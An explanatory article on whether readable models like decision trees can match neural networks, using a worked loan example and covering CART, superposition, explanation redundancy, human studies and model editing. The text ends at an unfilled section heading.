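# Decision trees, large neural networks and hybrids of the two: can a model be both readable and capable?

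## What is the trade-off between decision trees and neural networks?

Decision trees and neural networks are models that computers fit to data to make predictions. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the input, and each result determines which branch to follow, until an endpoint called a leaf gives the prediction. A neural network passes the input through layers of arithmetic that use numbers called weights, and the largest networks have many billions of them. People can read a small tree, check it and change any part they disagree with. Nobody can do this with a large neural network, but large networks can recognise images and write text far better than any small tree can.

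The trade-off is the idea that a more readable model must be less accurate. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that strong restrictions on the functions a simple model can express make it readable but also keep it from learning complicated relations.

### A tree for a loan decision

Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 past loans, 300 of which ended in default (all figures in this example are invented). In a tree with three tests, the first might be whether debt payments take more than 40% of the applicant's income. Applicants at or below 40% are then tested on whether they have missed any payments in the past two years, and those above it on whether they have held their current job for more than five years. The tree therefore has four leaves.

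| Debt payments | Next test | Past loans | Defaults | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of income or less | No missed payments | 500 | 20 (4%) | Repays |
| 40% of income or less | One or more missed | 100 | 60 (60%) | Defaults |
| Over 40% of income | More than five years in job | 150 | 30 (20%) | Repays |
| Over 40% of income | Five years or less in job | 250 | 190 (76%) | Defaults |

Each leaf predicts whatever happened to most of the past loans that reached it. The tree is therefore wrong about 20 + 40 + 30 + 60 = 150 of the 1,000 loans, an error rate of 15%.

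An applicant whose debt payments come to 45% of her income and who has held her job for seven years goes right at the top test, passes the job test, and reaches the leaf where 30 of 150 borrowers defaulted. The tree therefore predicts, after two comparisons, that she will repay. A loan officer can see that her record of missed payments played no part, and can add a test below that leaf if this seems unwise. Each test here is an axis-aligned split, meaning that it compares one feature with one threshold, so it can be described in plain text. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150" as a medical example, but also warns that a deep tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

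Bank staff could write such a tree by hand. More often an algorithm grows it from the records, and the classic one is CART (short for classification and regression trees), which the statistician Leo Breiman and three co-authors published in 1984. CART looks for splits that make the resulting groups less mixed. The measure of how mixed a group is goes by the name of impurity. One common version is the entropy: if a fraction m of the group defaulted, then

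H(m) = −m log₂ m − (1 − m) log₂(1 − m).

Entropy is 0 when everyone in the group had the same outcome and 1 when the group is split evenly. For the bank's 1,000 loans, m = 0.3 and the entropy is 0.881. The debt test divides them into 600 loans with 80 defaults (entropy 0.567) and 400 loans with 220 defaults (entropy 0.993). CART weights the two entropies by group size, 0.6 × 0.567 + 0.4 × 0.993 = 0.737, so the split lowers the entropy by 0.144. If a test on age produced two groups of 500 with 160 and 140 defaults, the weighted entropy would be 0.880, a reduction of about 0.001, so CART would choose the debt test. It compares every feature and threshold this way, uses the best split, and repeats the process within each of the two groups. Afterwards it prunes branches that contribute too little.

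CART picks the best next split, which does not necessarily lead to the best tree. A test that looks poor by itself may make two excellent tests possible below it, and CART will miss the combination. Rudin (2025) points out in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that the algorithm optimises no overall objective, and that computers in 1984 could hardly have done better. Exact search for the best tree is still hard in general, but according to Rudin, current methods can find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes, even on large datasets.

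### Inside a neural network

A neural network consists of simple units, or neurons, arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function to the total. One common choice, the ReLU, passes on a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so that it acts as a threshold. For the applicant above, a unit might compute

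2 × 0.45 (debt ratio) − 0.1 × 7 (years in job) + 0.6 × 0 (missed payments) + 0.1 = 0.3

and send 0.3 to the next layer. With twelve years in the job the total would be −0.2 and the unit would send zero. The next layer does the same with the outputs of this one, and so on up to the prediction.

None of these weights is labelled. Training starts from random values and repeatedly adjusts all of them in whatever direction lowers the prediction error. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how the models learn but not what they learn. Even the size of a single weight has no fixed meaning. Multiplying the bias and all the incoming weights of the unit above by ten, and dividing its outgoing weights by ten, gives a network that makes exactly the same predictions. The unit's contribution depends on how every later layer uses its output.

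Some neurons can be labelled after training by observing which inputs make them respond. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) mentions neurons in vision models that detect curves, but adds that neurons with a single clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "is written in French".

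Elhage and colleagues showed this in very small networks trained on artificial data. In one case, the network had to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present together, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was nearly always absent, it kept all five as directions in a plane, spaced like the points of a pentagon.

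When five feature directions form a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart, and the cosine of 72° is 0.31. If one feature is present with value 1, a readout along a neighbouring direction therefore picks up a false 0.31, which is called interference. A bias of −0.31 followed by a ReLU removes it, but also shrinks the true reading from 1 to 0.69. If two features that are not neighbours occur together, both of their readings fall to zero, and the absent feature between them reads 0.31. The scheme is worthwhile only because rare features seldom occur together. Since the network has just two neurons for five directions, neither neuron can stand for a single feature.

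Evidence for superposition in full-sized models is less direct. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) found strong superposition in all four families of open language models it examined, but Barez and colleagues still class superposition among the core hypotheses of their field. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that a neuron with several meanings does not prove superposition, because two features stored without any overlap also produce such neurons if their directions are rotated away from the neurons' own axes. In either case, reading a network one neuron at a time does not explain it the way reading a tree one test at a time does.

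### Why a forest is not as readable as a tree

Trees can also become unreadable when many are combined. Single trees are unstable. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, reported that removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce quite a different tree with almost the same error. A tree ensemble exploits this instability by growing many trees and combining them, so that their individual errors tend to cancel. A random forest randomly restricts the features each tree can choose from, then combines the trees by vote. In boosting, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and the model adds up their outputs.

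A forest of decision trees can be much more accurate than a single tree, though the gain varies by dataset. In recognising printed letters, Breiman measured an error of 12.4% for a single tree and 3.4% for a forest. On a diabetes dataset, the errors were 25.3% and 24.2%.

Each test in a forest is as easy to read as one in a single tree, but no single path explains a prediction. With 100 trees, the loan applicant ends up in 100 leaves, and the outcome depends on the vote count. Rewriting the forest as one tree does not help much. Suppose each of the 100 trees has three tests, and the 300 tests are split evenly among three numerical features, all at different thresholds. They can divide the space of applicants into 101 × 101 × 101 boxes, just over a million, each with its own vote count. A large ensemble of small trees is therefore a black box, a model in which a person cannot follow how the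 input leads to the output.

### The Pareto frontier

Describing a trade-off requires measuring models on two scales. We can compare five invented models for the bank by their error and their number of leaves, a rough stand-in for readability (the next section covers better measures).

| Model | Leaves | Error | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: tree with the debt test only | 2 | 26% | Yes |
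| B: the three-test tree above | 4 | 15% | Yes |
| C: tree with badly chosen tests | 10 | 17% | No, B is smaller and more accurate |
| D: larger tree | 12 | 12% | Yes |
| E: forest of 100 four-leaf trees | 400 | 9% | Yes |

The Pareto frontier is the set of models for which neither quantity can improve without the other getting worse. Here it consists of A, B, D and E. On a plot, they form a curve that drops steeply and then flattens. C is not on the frontier, so the bank has no reason to use it, however much or little it values readability.

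Going from B to D raises accuracy by three points but adds eight leaves. This is a move along the frontier, and whether it is worthwhile depends on what the bank needs. Now suppose a better search algorithm finds a tree F with four leaves and an error of 12%. F moves the frontier itself, because it is more accurate than B at the same size and smaller than D at the same error. B and D are no longer on the frontier, and the bank can improve on either one without giving anything up.

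People often confuse moving along a trade-off curve with shifting the curve itself, partly because any model with an adjustable setting traces out a curve. Schwartz and colleagues study trees that pass some of their inputs to a black box. Passing on more inputs lowers the error but leaves fewer decisions that anyone can read, so it only moves along the curve. A method that reached a lower error while passing on the same share of inputs would shift the curve. A frontier drawn from experiments also contains only the models that somebody has found. Even if the best small tree that CART finds does worse than a forest, a better small tree may exist.

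### Where the idea came from

Breiman's 2001 paper, the usual starting point, divided statisticians into two cultures. One assumed a simple model of how the data arose and estimated its parameters. The other treated that process as unknown and judged an algorithm by how well it predicted. Breiman estimated that the second group made up 2% of the profession and argued for joining it. He also graded his own inventions. Single trees got an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, while forests got an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma, and advised going for accuracy first and then trying to understand the result.

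A chart made the trade-off between accuracy and explainability familiar. It appeared in Gunning's 2016 slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, was preparing a programme on explainable AI. The chart plotted families of models by prediction accuracy and explainability. Gunning and Aha's later account, *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describes deep learning as the best performer and the hardest to explain, and decision trees as the least accurate and easiest to explain. The programme's stated aim was to produce more explainable models while keeping performance high.

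In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. She objected that the chart was not based on data, that its axes had no units, and that comparing a tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 would hardly be fair. She also cited her own project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid. The algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but being able to read the models let her team find errors in the data and improve the predictions considerably.

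Gunning's slides already marked the chart's explainability axis as "notional", so there is little left to argue about the chart itself. Breiman's grades are harder to dismiss because he had measured the errors. But he measured CART, and Rudin replies that he mistook the limits of one algorithm for the limits of trees. Her own claim is mainly about tabular data, meaning rows and columns with meaningful features, and a later section reviews the evidence on such data. She accepts that neural networks have a large lead on images and language.

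### Ways of combining the two

A hybrid model combines a part people can read with a part they cannot, or builds readable structure into a neural network. Later sections cover six approaches.

- In deferral, a small tree decides the inputs it can handle and hands the rest to a black box.
- Neural trees keep the branching structure but put a small network in place of the simple test at each node, an idea that Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, describe as gaining accuracy at some cost in interpretability.
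- Distillation trains a tree or a readable program to reproduce the outputs of a network.
- A concept bottleneck makes a network translate raw input, such as a photograph, into named quantities, from which a tree can then make the decision.
- Weight-sparse training forces nearly all of a network's weights to zero, and *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that the parts needed for simple tasks came out roughly 16 times smaller than in ordinary networks of similar ability.
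- Concept-based language models apply the bottleneck idea to text, so that each prediction of the next word has to pass through concepts with names.

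## What makes a model readable or editable, and how is that measured?

The number of leaves is a rough measure of how readable a decision tree is, but it does not apply to neural networks. Researchers have proposed several measures that apply to both kinds of model, but these sometimes rank the readability of the same two models differently.

### Working through a model by hand

The strictest standard for readability is whether a person, given the input and the model's parameters, can work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Zachary Lipton calls this simulatability in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. The bank's three-test tree meets this standard easily, but a network with a billion weights does not, because a single prediction would take about 32 years at one multiplication per second.

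Lipton argues that this limit depends more on a model's size than on its type. People may disagree about what a "reasonable" time is, but the limits of human cognition keep that disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. A large enough tree therefore fails too, and may be less transparent than a compact network. A full tree with ten levels of tests has 1,023 tests and 1,024 leaves, while a network with three inputs, two hidden units and one output has only 11 weights and biases.

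For a single prediction, however, the large tree takes about as much work to follow as the small network, since one applicant requires ten comparisons in the tree and eight multiplications in the network. Lipton accordingly separates a model's size from the work that one prediction requires. Large trees do badly on size but well on work per prediction.

A second measure is decomposability, which is whether each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning of its own. Even the large tree does well here, since anyone can put each of its 1,023 tests into words, while the network's 11 numbers can't be explained individually in this way. But the inputs must also be meaningful. The test "pixel 312 is brighter than 0.4" is clear but tells a reader almost nothing about what is in the photograph.

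The meaning of a part can also depend on the rest of the model. In Lipton's example, the weight on vaccination in a linear model of flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or immune deficiency. Trees have the same problem in a milder form. In the bank's tree, missed payments matter only for applicants whose debt payments are at or below 40% of income, so a reader can't judge that test without reading the one above it.

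### Explanations that settle the prediction

Often a person wants to understand one decision rather than the whole model. Schwartz and colleagues ask for sufficient explanations, meaning that every input an explanation applies to gets the same prediction. A path from the root of a tree to a leaf is always a sufficient explanation. For example, every applicant with debt payments over 40% of income and more than five years in the job gets the prediction "repays", whatever else is true of them.

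Common methods for explaining black boxes give no such guarantee, so two applicants could receive the same explanation but opposite decisions. LIME, one such method, fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour around one input. Schwartz and colleagues point out that the user typically does not know how accurate this approximation is or how far from the input it holds.

A sufficient explanation can still mislead by including unnecessary conditions. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) gives the example of a tree for the rule "x1 or x2". Each feature is 0 or 1, and the tree predicts 1 if at least one feature is 1. It tests x1 first, then x2 only if x1 is 0. For the input (0, 1), the path is therefore "x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, so predict 1". But x2 = 1 is enough for that prediction whatever x1 is. The path correctly records what the tree computed, but a reader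 who takes it as the reason for the prediction will think that x1 had to be 0.

Their second example is a tree that predicts whether people will play tennis, built with commercial software for interpretable trees. For a humid, overcast day, the path lists both conditions, although the overcast sky alone is enough for the prediction.

The problem can grow with the number of features. Suppose a bank rejects anyone who shows at least one of ten warning signs. Any tree for this rule that checks one sign at a time must have a path on which the first nine signs checked are absent and the tenth is present. That path has ten tests, but the last one is enough to explain the rejection. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove this for any number of features and any order of tests, so a better search for small trees cannot remove the redundancy.

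They also found redundant tests in published trees that other researchers had optimised to be small and accurate. Between 55% and 75% of the paths in these trees contained redundant tests, and up to 60% of the features on such a path were unnecessary. In trees for some more complex datasets, unnecessary features outnumbered necessary ones by more than seven to one.

A computer can remove the redundant tests quickly. For each path that leads to a different prediction, it lists the features that rule that path out. The explanation must keep at least one feature from each list. In the "x1 or x2" tree, only the path "x1 = 0 and x2 = 0" predicts 0, and for the input (0, 1) only x2 rules it out, so the explanation shrinks to x2 = 1. Izza and colleagues report that this takes negligible time compared with growing the tree.

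The bank's tree has no redundant tests, but a prediction can still have more than one correct explanation. The applicant with debt payments of 45% and seven years in her job has also missed no payments. Her path through the tree explains the prediction by her debt and her years in the job. "No missed payments and more than five years in the job" is also sufficient, because anyone who meets both conditions gets "repays" on either side of the top test. Neither explanation can be shortened, but only the second shows that her debt does not matter as long as the other two facts hold.

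### How hard a model is to question

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) turned this kind of questioning into a formal measure. It defines one class of models as more interpretable than another, for a given question, if a computer can answer that question about models in the first class with fundamentally less work. The models it considers take yes/no features and give a yes/no answer.

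The bank's tree predicts that an applicant with debt payments of 45%, two years in her job and no missed payments will default. One question is how few features would have to change to reverse the prediction. The answer is one, since either lower debt payments or a longer time in the job would do it. Another is which smallest set of her features guarantees the prediction, and the answer is her debt payments and time in the job together. A third is how many combinations of the other features lead to a favourable outcome when some features are fixed. If we know only that someone has missed no payments, three of the four combinations of debt payments and time in the job lead to "repays".

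| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses the prediction? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient set of features? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this given set of features sufficient? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| How many combinations give a "yes"? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

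Polynomial time means the work grows manageably with the size of the model. For NP-complete and coNP-complete problems, nobody knows a method that avoids exponential growth in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are thought to be harder still. #P is the class of counting problems that corresponds to NP.

To find the smallest change in a tree, a program works upwards from the leaves, visiting each test once. It gives each leaf with the desired prediction a count of zero and rules out the other leaves. At each test, it adds one to the count for the branch that the applicant would have to change a feature to follow, then keeps the lower of the two branches' counts. For the applicant above, reaching "repays" takes one change on either side of the top test, so the answer is one.

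Nothing similar works for networks in general, because their units can act as logic gates. With inputs of 0 or 1, ReLU(1 − x) computes "not x", and ReLU(x + y − 1) computes "x and y". A network can therefore encode any logical formula, and counting the inputs it accepts is as hard as counting the formula's solutions.

All four questions are easier to answer for trees than for networks. Neither trees nor linear models are easier overall, because the second question is easier for linear models and the fourth is easier for trees. Barceló and colleagues also found some support for the idea that deeper networks are harder to interpret. If the weights have limited precision and further assumptions from complexity theory hold, the smallest-change question is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

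The second row is consistent with the fast method for shortening tree paths because the two results concern different tasks. The fast method finds an explanation from which no more features can be removed, but a different explanation may have fewer features. Finding the smallest explanation is the hard problem.

Later work applies the same approach to other models. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) show in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that explaining an ensemble is intractable in general, even if each model in it has a small fixed size. Explaining an ensemble of only a few trees is tractable, but explaining one of only a few linear models is not. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) covers models that add up one contribution per feature, which most people regard as readable. How hard these are to explain depends on what values the features can take and on whether the model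 predicts a number or a category.

How readable a forest is also depends on the question being asked about it. SHAP values divide a prediction into contributions from each feature. Seet and colleagues note that an efficient algorithm can compute these values exactly for both single trees and large ensembles. Neural networks usually require approximations.

These results have two limits as measures of readability. They describe the worst case, so a particular network may be much easier to analyse than the hardest one of its size. They also measure how the work grows with the size of the model, so a question that can be answered in polynomial time can still be impractical if the tree is enormous. Barceló and colleagues do not present their measure as definitive, and they acknowledge that most definitions of interpretability refer to people.

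### Experiments with people

In the largest experiments covered here, people did not use readable models as well as one might expect. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people in four experiments to estimate New York apartment prices with help from a linear model. Everyone who had the model saw the same apartments and the same predictions. The model used two or eight features, and participants saw either its output alone or its weights as well. In the first experiment, 252 of the 1,250 participants had no model.

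For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, so in that sense it was the most readable. But they followed it no more closely than others followed the eight-feature black box. The model was on average more accurate than they were, so they would have done better to accept its predictions unchanged.

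Seeing the weights even made people worse at catching a serious mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see this weight corrected the price less than those who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US median, gave the same result.

The likely cause is information overload. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than those who saw them in the first two experiments. In the fourth, the researchers added a note that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested members of the public on a linear model, so professionals using a small tree might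 do better. But the experiments show that someone can predict a model's output well and still fail to notice when it is wrong.

Studies of trees have mostly measured how well people can use them. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) asked 69 people 98 questions about trees with 3 to 11 leaves. Difficulty depended most on the depth of the deepest leaf a person had to reach to answer the question. This supports Lipton's distinction, because two trees with the same number of leaves can require very different amounts of work for the same question.

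Layout also affects how readable a model is. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared trees with lists of rules and with decision tables, which set out combinations of conditions and their outcomes in a grid. According to *Explainable Predictive Process Monitoring* (2022), the study had 51 non-expert participants, and tables significantly outperformed the other formats. Piltaver and colleagues report that the participants were business students who had never used any of the formats. Since a tree and a table can represent the same function, some of the readability people experience comes from the presentation.

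People do not always prefer the smaller model either. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) describes an experiment in which students found larger models more comprehensible on a dataset about labour agreements, but smaller ones on a dataset about contact lenses. The experimenters attributed this to the students knowing less about contact lenses. In an earlier study, medical experts rejected rules from a decision tree as too short. An expert may want to see the other evidence that supports a diagnosis, even if the model can make the diagnosis without it.

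Preferences also differ between professions. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) tested four ways of writing models for loans and fraud detection. With every format, participants correctly answered between 92% and 100% of questions about the effect of a given condition. Finance and risk professionals chose a rule based on the direction of each effect in 57% of assessments and a points system in 29%. AI researchers chose them in 18% and 72%, so no single readability score would describe both groups.

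### Editing trees and additive models

Understanding a model is often a step towards correcting it. A tree is easy to correct because changing the prediction at a leaf affects exactly the inputs that reach it. Suppose the bank decides to reject applicants with debt payments over 40% of income, even if they have held their job for more than five years. It changes one leaf, which alters the prediction for 150 of the 1,000 past loans and leaves the other 850 unchanged.

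The bank can also calculate the added error in advance. The old prediction was wrong for 30 of those 150 loans and the new one would be wrong for 120, so the tree's overall error would rise from 15% to 24%. The edit might still be right if the bank expects a recession that its records do not reflect. The effect of changing a test is nearly as predictable. If the bank lowers the top threshold from 40% to 35%, only applicants between the two figures can get a different prediction.

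In a forest of 100 trees, by contrast, changing one leaf changes one vote in 100. To reverse a decision, the bank may have to edit dozens of trees, each of which groups applicants differently.

The best-known argument for editable models comes from a medical example that Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 and Lipton retells. A model trained to predict which pneumonia patients would die gave a lower risk to those who also had asthma. The pattern was real, presumably because patients with asthma had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed care urgently might have treated these patients less aggressively and put them in danger.

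Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, since the prediction was accurate as long as the treatment stayed the same. Somebody had to see the pattern and know enough medicine to object. In the original 1990s project, a program that learned readable rules had exposed the pattern. The researchers then decided against a more accurate neural network, because it might contain other dangerous patterns they could not see.

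Caruana's team later used a generalised additive model, which has the form

y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

Each function f depends on one feature, so a doctor can see how predicted risk changes with age in one graph and with blood pressure in another. If the contribution of asthma is −0.5, setting it to zero raises the total by 0.5 for every patient with asthma and changes nothing for anyone else. GAM Changer, a tool that Caruana and others presented in 2022, lets users make such edits on screen, for example by flattening part of a curve or forcing it to rise steadily.

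An exact edit may not remove the whole problem. If the model also includes asthma medication, that term may carry the same misleading pattern, and the doctor would have to find and change it too. Retraining the model without the asthma feature could make this worse, because the other terms would adjust to compensate.

Seet and colleagues explain that additive models also cannot represent effects that depend on a combination of features unless they include extra terms such as g(x₁, x₂). A person can still plot each pair term as a surface, but 20 features have 190 pairs, and editing one feature may require changing 19 of those terms.

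### Editing facts in a language model

Neural networks can be edited too, but not as precisely. In 2022 Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, a method for changing a single fact in a language model, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. It treats one layer as a store of associations. The layer receives a key k, a list of numbers that represents the subject, and multiplies it by a weight matrix W to produce a value that later layers use to complete the sentence. ROME calculates the value v that would lead to the new answer and changes W so that k produces v. A follow-up method, MEMIT, spreads the changes over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once.

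A simplified version of the calculation shows why side effects arise. The smallest change to W that turns the old value Wk into v is

W′ = W + (v − Wk) kᵀ / (kᵀk).

The output for any other key q then changes by (v − Wk) multiplied by (k · q)/(k · k). The change is zero only if q is perpendicular to k. A network that stores more keys than it has dimensions cannot make them all perpendicular to one another.

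In the pentagon from the previous section, which has five features in two dimensions, an edit that moves the output for one feature by 1 also moves the outputs for the two neighbouring features by 0.31 and those for the other two by −0.81. ROME reduces such side effects by accounting for which keys are common in ordinary text. This correction makes no difference in the pentagon, because the five directions are evenly spread. A full-sized network has far more dimensions, so one edit may have only a tiny effect on any unrelated fact, but these effects can add up over many edits.

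These methods worked much less well in later tests than first reported. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Yang, Sun and colleagues used them to correct language models' wrong answers to ordinary questions. The edits succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. One reason was that earlier evaluations gave the model the correct beginning of the answer as it produced the rest. When the researchers made edits one after another, the methods failed drastically after only 1,000 edits.

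People can control some models without understanding them. Seet and colleagues distinguish interpretability from controllability, the ability to change a model's behaviour reliably from outside. Their main example is activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern of numbers to a network's internal signals while it runs, and which can work without anyone knowing how the network produces its answers. (A later section covers steering through named concepts.) But someone who steers a network has to test it to find out what the change affects, whereas a loan officer who edits a leaf of a decision tree can list every kind of applicant the change will affect.

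### Measures for comparing hybrids

None of these measures suits every hybrid, because each design leaves a different part unreadable. For a tree that defers some inputs to a black box, the natural measure is coverage, the share of inputs that the tree decides by itself and that therefore have a sufficient explanation. Coverage doesn't measure the length of those explanations, so a fair comparison should also report how many tests a typical path contains after redundant ones are removed. If two hybrids both cover 80% of inputs, one with paths of three tests is more readable than one with paths of twelve.

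A tree that imitates a network can be short and clear but still misrepresent the network, so the important measure is fidelity, which is how often the two agree. For weight-sparse networks, researchers count the connections in the circuit that performs a task. Concept bottlenecks allow a more practical test, in which someone corrects a concept by hand and checks whether this also corrects the prediction.

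All these measures cost less than experiments with people, but none can replace them. The apartment studies show that seeing how a model works can make users less likely to catch a mistake, and naming a network's internal parts may also create a false sense of understanding. If a hybrid is meant to help people find errors, the most direct test is whether they find more errors with it than with an equally accurate black box.

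## Why can a tree not simply be grown until it matches a large network?

A tree fits its training data more closely as it gains leaves, but for many functions it would need more leaves than a computer can store to match a large network. It would also need more examples than anyone has. Even with enough storage and examples, no known algorithm reliably finds the best tree.

### Rules that need too many leaves

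The standard example is parity, or whether a list of bits contains an odd number of ones. A hallway light with three switches works this way, because flipping any switch turns the light on or off.

If a path through a tree reaches a leaf without testing one of the bits, two inputs that differ only in that bit can reach the same leaf and get the same prediction. But changing one bit always changes the parity, so the prediction is wrong for one of them. A correct tree must therefore test every bit on every path, which leaves exactly one input at each leaf. Since n bits have 2ⁿ possible values, the tree needs 2ⁿ leaves, or 8 for three bits and 1,048,576 for 20.

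A smaller tree that tests only 19 of the 20 bits on every path still has 524,288 leaves, but it is no more accurate than random guessing, because a leaf with an untested bit is wrong for exactly half of the inputs that reach it.

A neural network can compute the parity of 20 bits with 20 hidden units. If s is the number of ones, the formula is

ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2) − 2 ReLU(s − 3) + …

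The result is 0 when s = 0, rises to 1 at s = 1, falls back to 0 at s = 2, and continues in this zigzag. For s = 3 it is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1.

Parity is an extreme case and probably rare in real data, but ordinary counting rules can also require very large trees. In the previous section, a bank rejected anyone with at least one of ten warning signs, which takes a tree with 11 leaves. If the bank instead rejects anyone with at least five of the ten signs, the smallest tree has 462 leaves. With a threshold of ten signs out of 20, the smallest tree has 352,716 leaves.

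The proof resembles the one for parity. A path can end in rejection only if its tests have shown at least ten signs to be present, because otherwise the untested signs might all be absent. For an applicant with exactly ten signs, the tests must therefore have shown all ten, so no applicant with a different set of ten can reach the same leaf. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten signs from 20, so the tree needs at least that many rejection leaves. The same argument, applied to applicants with exactly 11 signs absent, shows that it also needs at least 167,960 acceptance leaves.

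A single neuron can apply this rule by adding up the signs and subtracting nine. A person can also read the rule easily as a points system, so it only becomes complicated when written as a tree.

### Boundaries that depend on two features at once

A tree also has difficulty comparing two features. Suppose a bank wants to know whether an applicant's savings (x₁) exceed her debts (x₂). On a plot of the two, the boundary is the diagonal line x₁ = x₂. One neuron can represent it exactly by computing x₁ − x₂ and checking whether the result is positive. An axis-aligned split can only produce a vertical or horizontal line, so a tree has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase.

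If both features run from 0 to 1, a tree can cut the square into k vertical strips and split each one at the height where the diagonal crosses its middle, which takes 2k leaves. In each strip, the tree misclassifies two small triangles with a combined area of 1/(4k²), so the total misclassified area is 1/(4k). If applicants are spread evenly across the square, a tree with 25 strips and 50 leaves misclassifies 1% of them. Halving the error takes twice as many leaves.

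The number of leaves a tree needs grows quickly with the number of features. To compare one feature with the average of two others, using steps of the same width, a tree needs a grid of 25 × 25 columns with two leaves in each, or 1,250 leaves. Each further feature in the average multiplies that number by 25.

When people know which quantities belong together, they can combine them in advance. For example, the top test of the bank's tree in the first section uses debt payments divided by income. For pixels and words, nobody knows all the useful combinations beforehand, and much of what a network learns in training is such combinations.

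Another solution is an oblique tree, in which each test compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) shows that a network with M neurons can represent an oblique tree with 2ᴹ leaves, so 20 neurons are enough for more than a million leaves. The network can be this small because many branches share the same neurons, whereas an ordinary tree stores the tests on each branch separately. But "0.8 × savings − 1.1 × debts + 0.3 × age is over 0.2" is harder to read than "age over 40", and a weighted sum of several hundred features is close to unreadable.

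### Each split divides the data

Even if a large tree could represent the right function, it would have to learn what to predict at each leaf from the examples that reach it. Each level of tests divides the examples into smaller groups. The table shows what happens to a million loans if each test divides its group in half. The last column gives the standard error of the estimated default rate at a leaf where the true rate is 30%.

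| Levels of tests | Leaves | Examples per leaf | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31,250 | 0.3 points |
| 10 | 1,024 | 977 | 1.5 points |
| 15 | 32,768 | 31 | 8 points |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | fewer than 1 | no usable estimate |

More data helps only slowly because each extra level doubles the number of examples needed. Going from 20 levels to 40 takes about a million times as much data.

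A network does not divide its data this way, so if missed payments raise the risk by the same amount for everyone, it can learn this from all one million loans. A tree has to learn the effect separately on each branch, using only that branch's examples. Boosting partly avoids this problem because each new tree starts with the full dataset, which is one reason ensembles predict better than single trees.

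### Finding a good tree

The best tree may also be very hard to find. Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved in 1976 that finding the tree that needs the fewest tests on average is NP-complete. Exact solvers can still handle small trees, as the next section explains.

CART avoids an exact search by choosing one split at a time, which can fail badly on parity. If the label is the parity of two bits whose four combinations are equally common, splitting on either bit leaves half of each group with odd parity, so the entropy stays at 1 and the split appears useless. A tree with four leaves would classify every input correctly, but its first test scores no better than a test on an irrelevant feature. If the data also contain 18 irrelevant features, CART has 2 chances in 20 of starting with one of the two bits that matter. For parity over more bits, no test lowers the entropy until the path has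 tested all but one of the relevant bits.

However, hardness results alone do not favour networks, because Avrim Blum and Rivest later proved that training a network of just three neurons is also NP-complete. The usual methods for training networks also struggle with parity over many bits. A practical difference is that training can revise every weight in a network at every step, while CART never revises its top test, so later tests can only split the groups that the first one created.

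### Rewriting a network as a tree

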